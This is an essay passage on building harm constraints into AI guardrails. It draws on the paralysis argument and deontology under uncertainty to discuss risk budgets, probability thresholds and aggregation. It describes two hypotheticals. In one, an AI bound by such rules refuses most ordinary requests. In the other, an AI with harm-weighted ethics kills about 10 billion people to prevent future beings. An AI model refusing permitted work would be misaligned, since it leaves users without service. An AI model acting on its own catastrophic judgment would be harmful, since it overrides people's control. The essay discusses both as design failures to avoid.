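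The formula assumes independent risks. If the 10% is instead the chance that a drug is toxic to everyone, treating 25 patients carries a 10% chance of harming all of them and a 90% chance of harming none. The expected number of patients harmed is 2.5 whether or not the risks are independent. A guardrail that checks one probability at a time gives the same result in both cases.

LawZero's safety case has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues concede that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so they have to assume that the total stays within its limit. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers given over a fixed period. The system has to stop once the budget runs out. If the operator resets the budget for each new conversation, the total is no longer limited.

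Moral rules such as "never kill an innocent person" raise a similar difficulty. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether he means to kill them. One proposal is that we may shoot if we are sure enough of his guilt, say 95%. Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, and each is guilty with an independent probability of 96%. The rule permits shooting each skier when they are considered separately, but it forbids shooting both because the chance that both are guilty is only about 92%.

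Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a right against being shot if innocent, and the pair has no further right, so the combined probability doesn't matter. For an AI system, this would mean tracking risk separately for each person. Twenty-five actions that each expose a different person to a 10% risk would count as 25 risks of 10%, while 25 such actions towards the same person would count as one risk of 93%. This approach suits a chatbot that talks to one user for months, but it doesn't limit how many people the system harms in total, and it is little help with a catastrophe that would strike everyone at once.

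A fixed probability threshold also ignores how bad the harm would be. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that gives you a small benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If the button had the same chance of killing a million people, the threshold would still allow you to press it. Lowering the threshold to zero would forbid almost every action, because almost any action has some chance of causing serious harm, as D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*.

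The obvious fix, which is to multiply each harm by its probability and limit the total, also counts the great many very unlikely harms in the distant future.

### The paralysis argument

In the paper, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen argue from five premises that common moral views about harm then forbid almost everything.

1. Almost anything we do can change who is born. Which child a couple conceives depends on timing, down to a fraction of a second. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and some of them will later conceive a different child because of it.
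2. The people born as a result will go on to harm and help others, and so will their descendants. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one extra motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. Other fatal accidents won't happen, because the driver was never born. Over the centuries these effects far outnumber the foreseeable ones, and we have no reason to expect more harm than benefit.
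3. Doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen.
4. A benefit to one person doesn't make up for an equal harm to another. Most people think it wrong to drive over someone on a narrow path in order to reach five others who are drowning.
5. Doing good has no similar advantage over letting good happen. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, you should hand it over.

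If you drive to the supermarket, you do both the distant harms and the distant benefits. If you sit still, harms and benefits of about the same size will happen anyway, but you only allow them. Let N be the expected number of distant deaths, with an equal number of lives saved, and let harm that you do count k times as much as anything else. The distant effects of driving then score N − kN, while those of sitting still score N − N, or zero. The trip is justified only if its foreseeable benefit B satisfies

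$$B>(k-1)\,N.$$

With k = 2 and N = 1,000, a trip to buy milk would have to save more than 1,000 lives. This implies that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and infer that something is wrong with the moral views behind it.

A harm constraint can have a problem similar to the one side-effect penalties had with the weather, where a more accurate simulation made the agent more reluctant to move. In the definition of Richens and colleagues, the zero in the formula prevents benefits to some people from cancelling harms to others. So if the default is inaction and the forecast runs for centuries, nearly every action would exceed any reasonable limit.

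### Replies

The simplest reply is that effects nobody could foresee don't matter morally, which is roughly the philosopher James Lenman's view. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that there is no good way to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones. An outcome can be foreseeable without being certain, and a fixed probability cutoff fails in the button example.

Another reply is that distant harms aren't our doing. Most come about through other people's choices, such as those of the careless driver who was born because of your trip. MacAskill and Mogensen point to an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator chooses to use them, and a competitor would have supplied them anyway, but the trader still seems to do wrong. The post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* defends a narrower sense of "cause". Your mother's schoolteacher affected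 when you were conceived, but we wouldn't say that the teacher caused your birth. This fits ordinary speech, and it also explains why the arms trader seems to do wrong, since the trader knows what the weapons are for. It is less helpful for a pre-action check, because such checks tend to miss harm that comes through a long chain of other people's decisions.

Another objection is that sitting still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you don't move, you suffocate them. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this but think such cases are unusual. They add that even if the argument doesn't require stillness, it probably requires something nearly as unattractive, such as never making plans.

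The reply most useful for AI is based on each person's risk before the act. For any particular person, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent a fatal accident as to cause one. Nobody's expected prospects get worse, so nobody has grounds to complain. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more patients on board. They think a community shouldn't buy this ambulance, even though it could lower everyone's risk of death, since anyone might be a pedestrian or a patient.

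The example is less decisive than they suggest. A fleet of driverless taxis that lowers everyone's risk will kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed, and few people would ban it for that reason. The ambulance seems worse because its AI runs over a person it can see. D'Alessandro favours a version of the philosopher Unruh's reply, which holds that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk beforehand.

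A guardrail could apply that rule by counting only harms whose estimated probability rises for some person or group. But the estimate depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for harm. Before CAST, most doctors would have said that the new heart drugs lowered their patients' risk. If an operator never studies late effects, its estimates won't rise for anyone, and the rule will permit all of the operator's actions. So the rule must also require operators to investigate harms that somebody could reasonably discover, and to treat only the remaining uncertainty as cancelling out.

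MacAskill and Mogensen themselves respond to the argument by accepting a demanding duty to improve the distant future. The argument then no longer rules out actions aimed at preventing human extinction, because their expected long-run benefits can outweigh their long-run harms. But only actions with that aim are permitted. A person could hardly ever buy milk just because they wanted some, and an AI system under the same rule would have to refuse most ordinary requests.

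### An AI that followed such rules

D'Alessandro doubts that an AI paralysed by moral scruples would be safe. A system that refuses most requests is likely to be replaced by one that doesn't, and a system that takes the rules seriously might do something worse than refuse.

He considers an AI that thinks harms weigh much more than benefits. Every human life contains some suffering, so the AI might conclude that it is wrong to help create people, even people who would be happy on the whole. It also expects humans to use it, or its successors, to settle other galaxies and create enormous numbers of new beings. Most philosophers who accept constraints on harm think you may not kill one person to stop others from killing five, but some think you may do a smaller wrong now to prevent yourself from doing greater wrongs later. An AI that held this view might decide to kill about 10 billion people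 painlessly to avoid helping to bring 10²³ or more into existence.

This scenario requires a very capable AI with an unusual combination of beliefs, and D'Alessandro doesn't claim that every version of such a morality leads to it. He concludes that moral behaviour and safety are separate goals, and that safety should come first when the risks are catastrophic, but he doesn't think teaching AI systems morality is pointless.

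Whether the scenario can arise also depends on how the designer writes the constraint. A rule to minimise the harm that the AI does over its lifetime might lead it to kill, whereas a rule against any single action whose harm exceeds a limit forbids the killing, whatever it would prevent later. Tracking lifetime harm is the natural remedy for small risks that add up, but a designer who uses it should also keep the limit on single actions and have the system stop when its harm budget runs out.

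In some cases, every option still breaks the limit, including stopping. D'Alessandro's example is a forced choice between a thousand deaths and human extinction. A threshold forbids both and provides no basis for preferring the first, so the designer also has to rank the forbidden actions.
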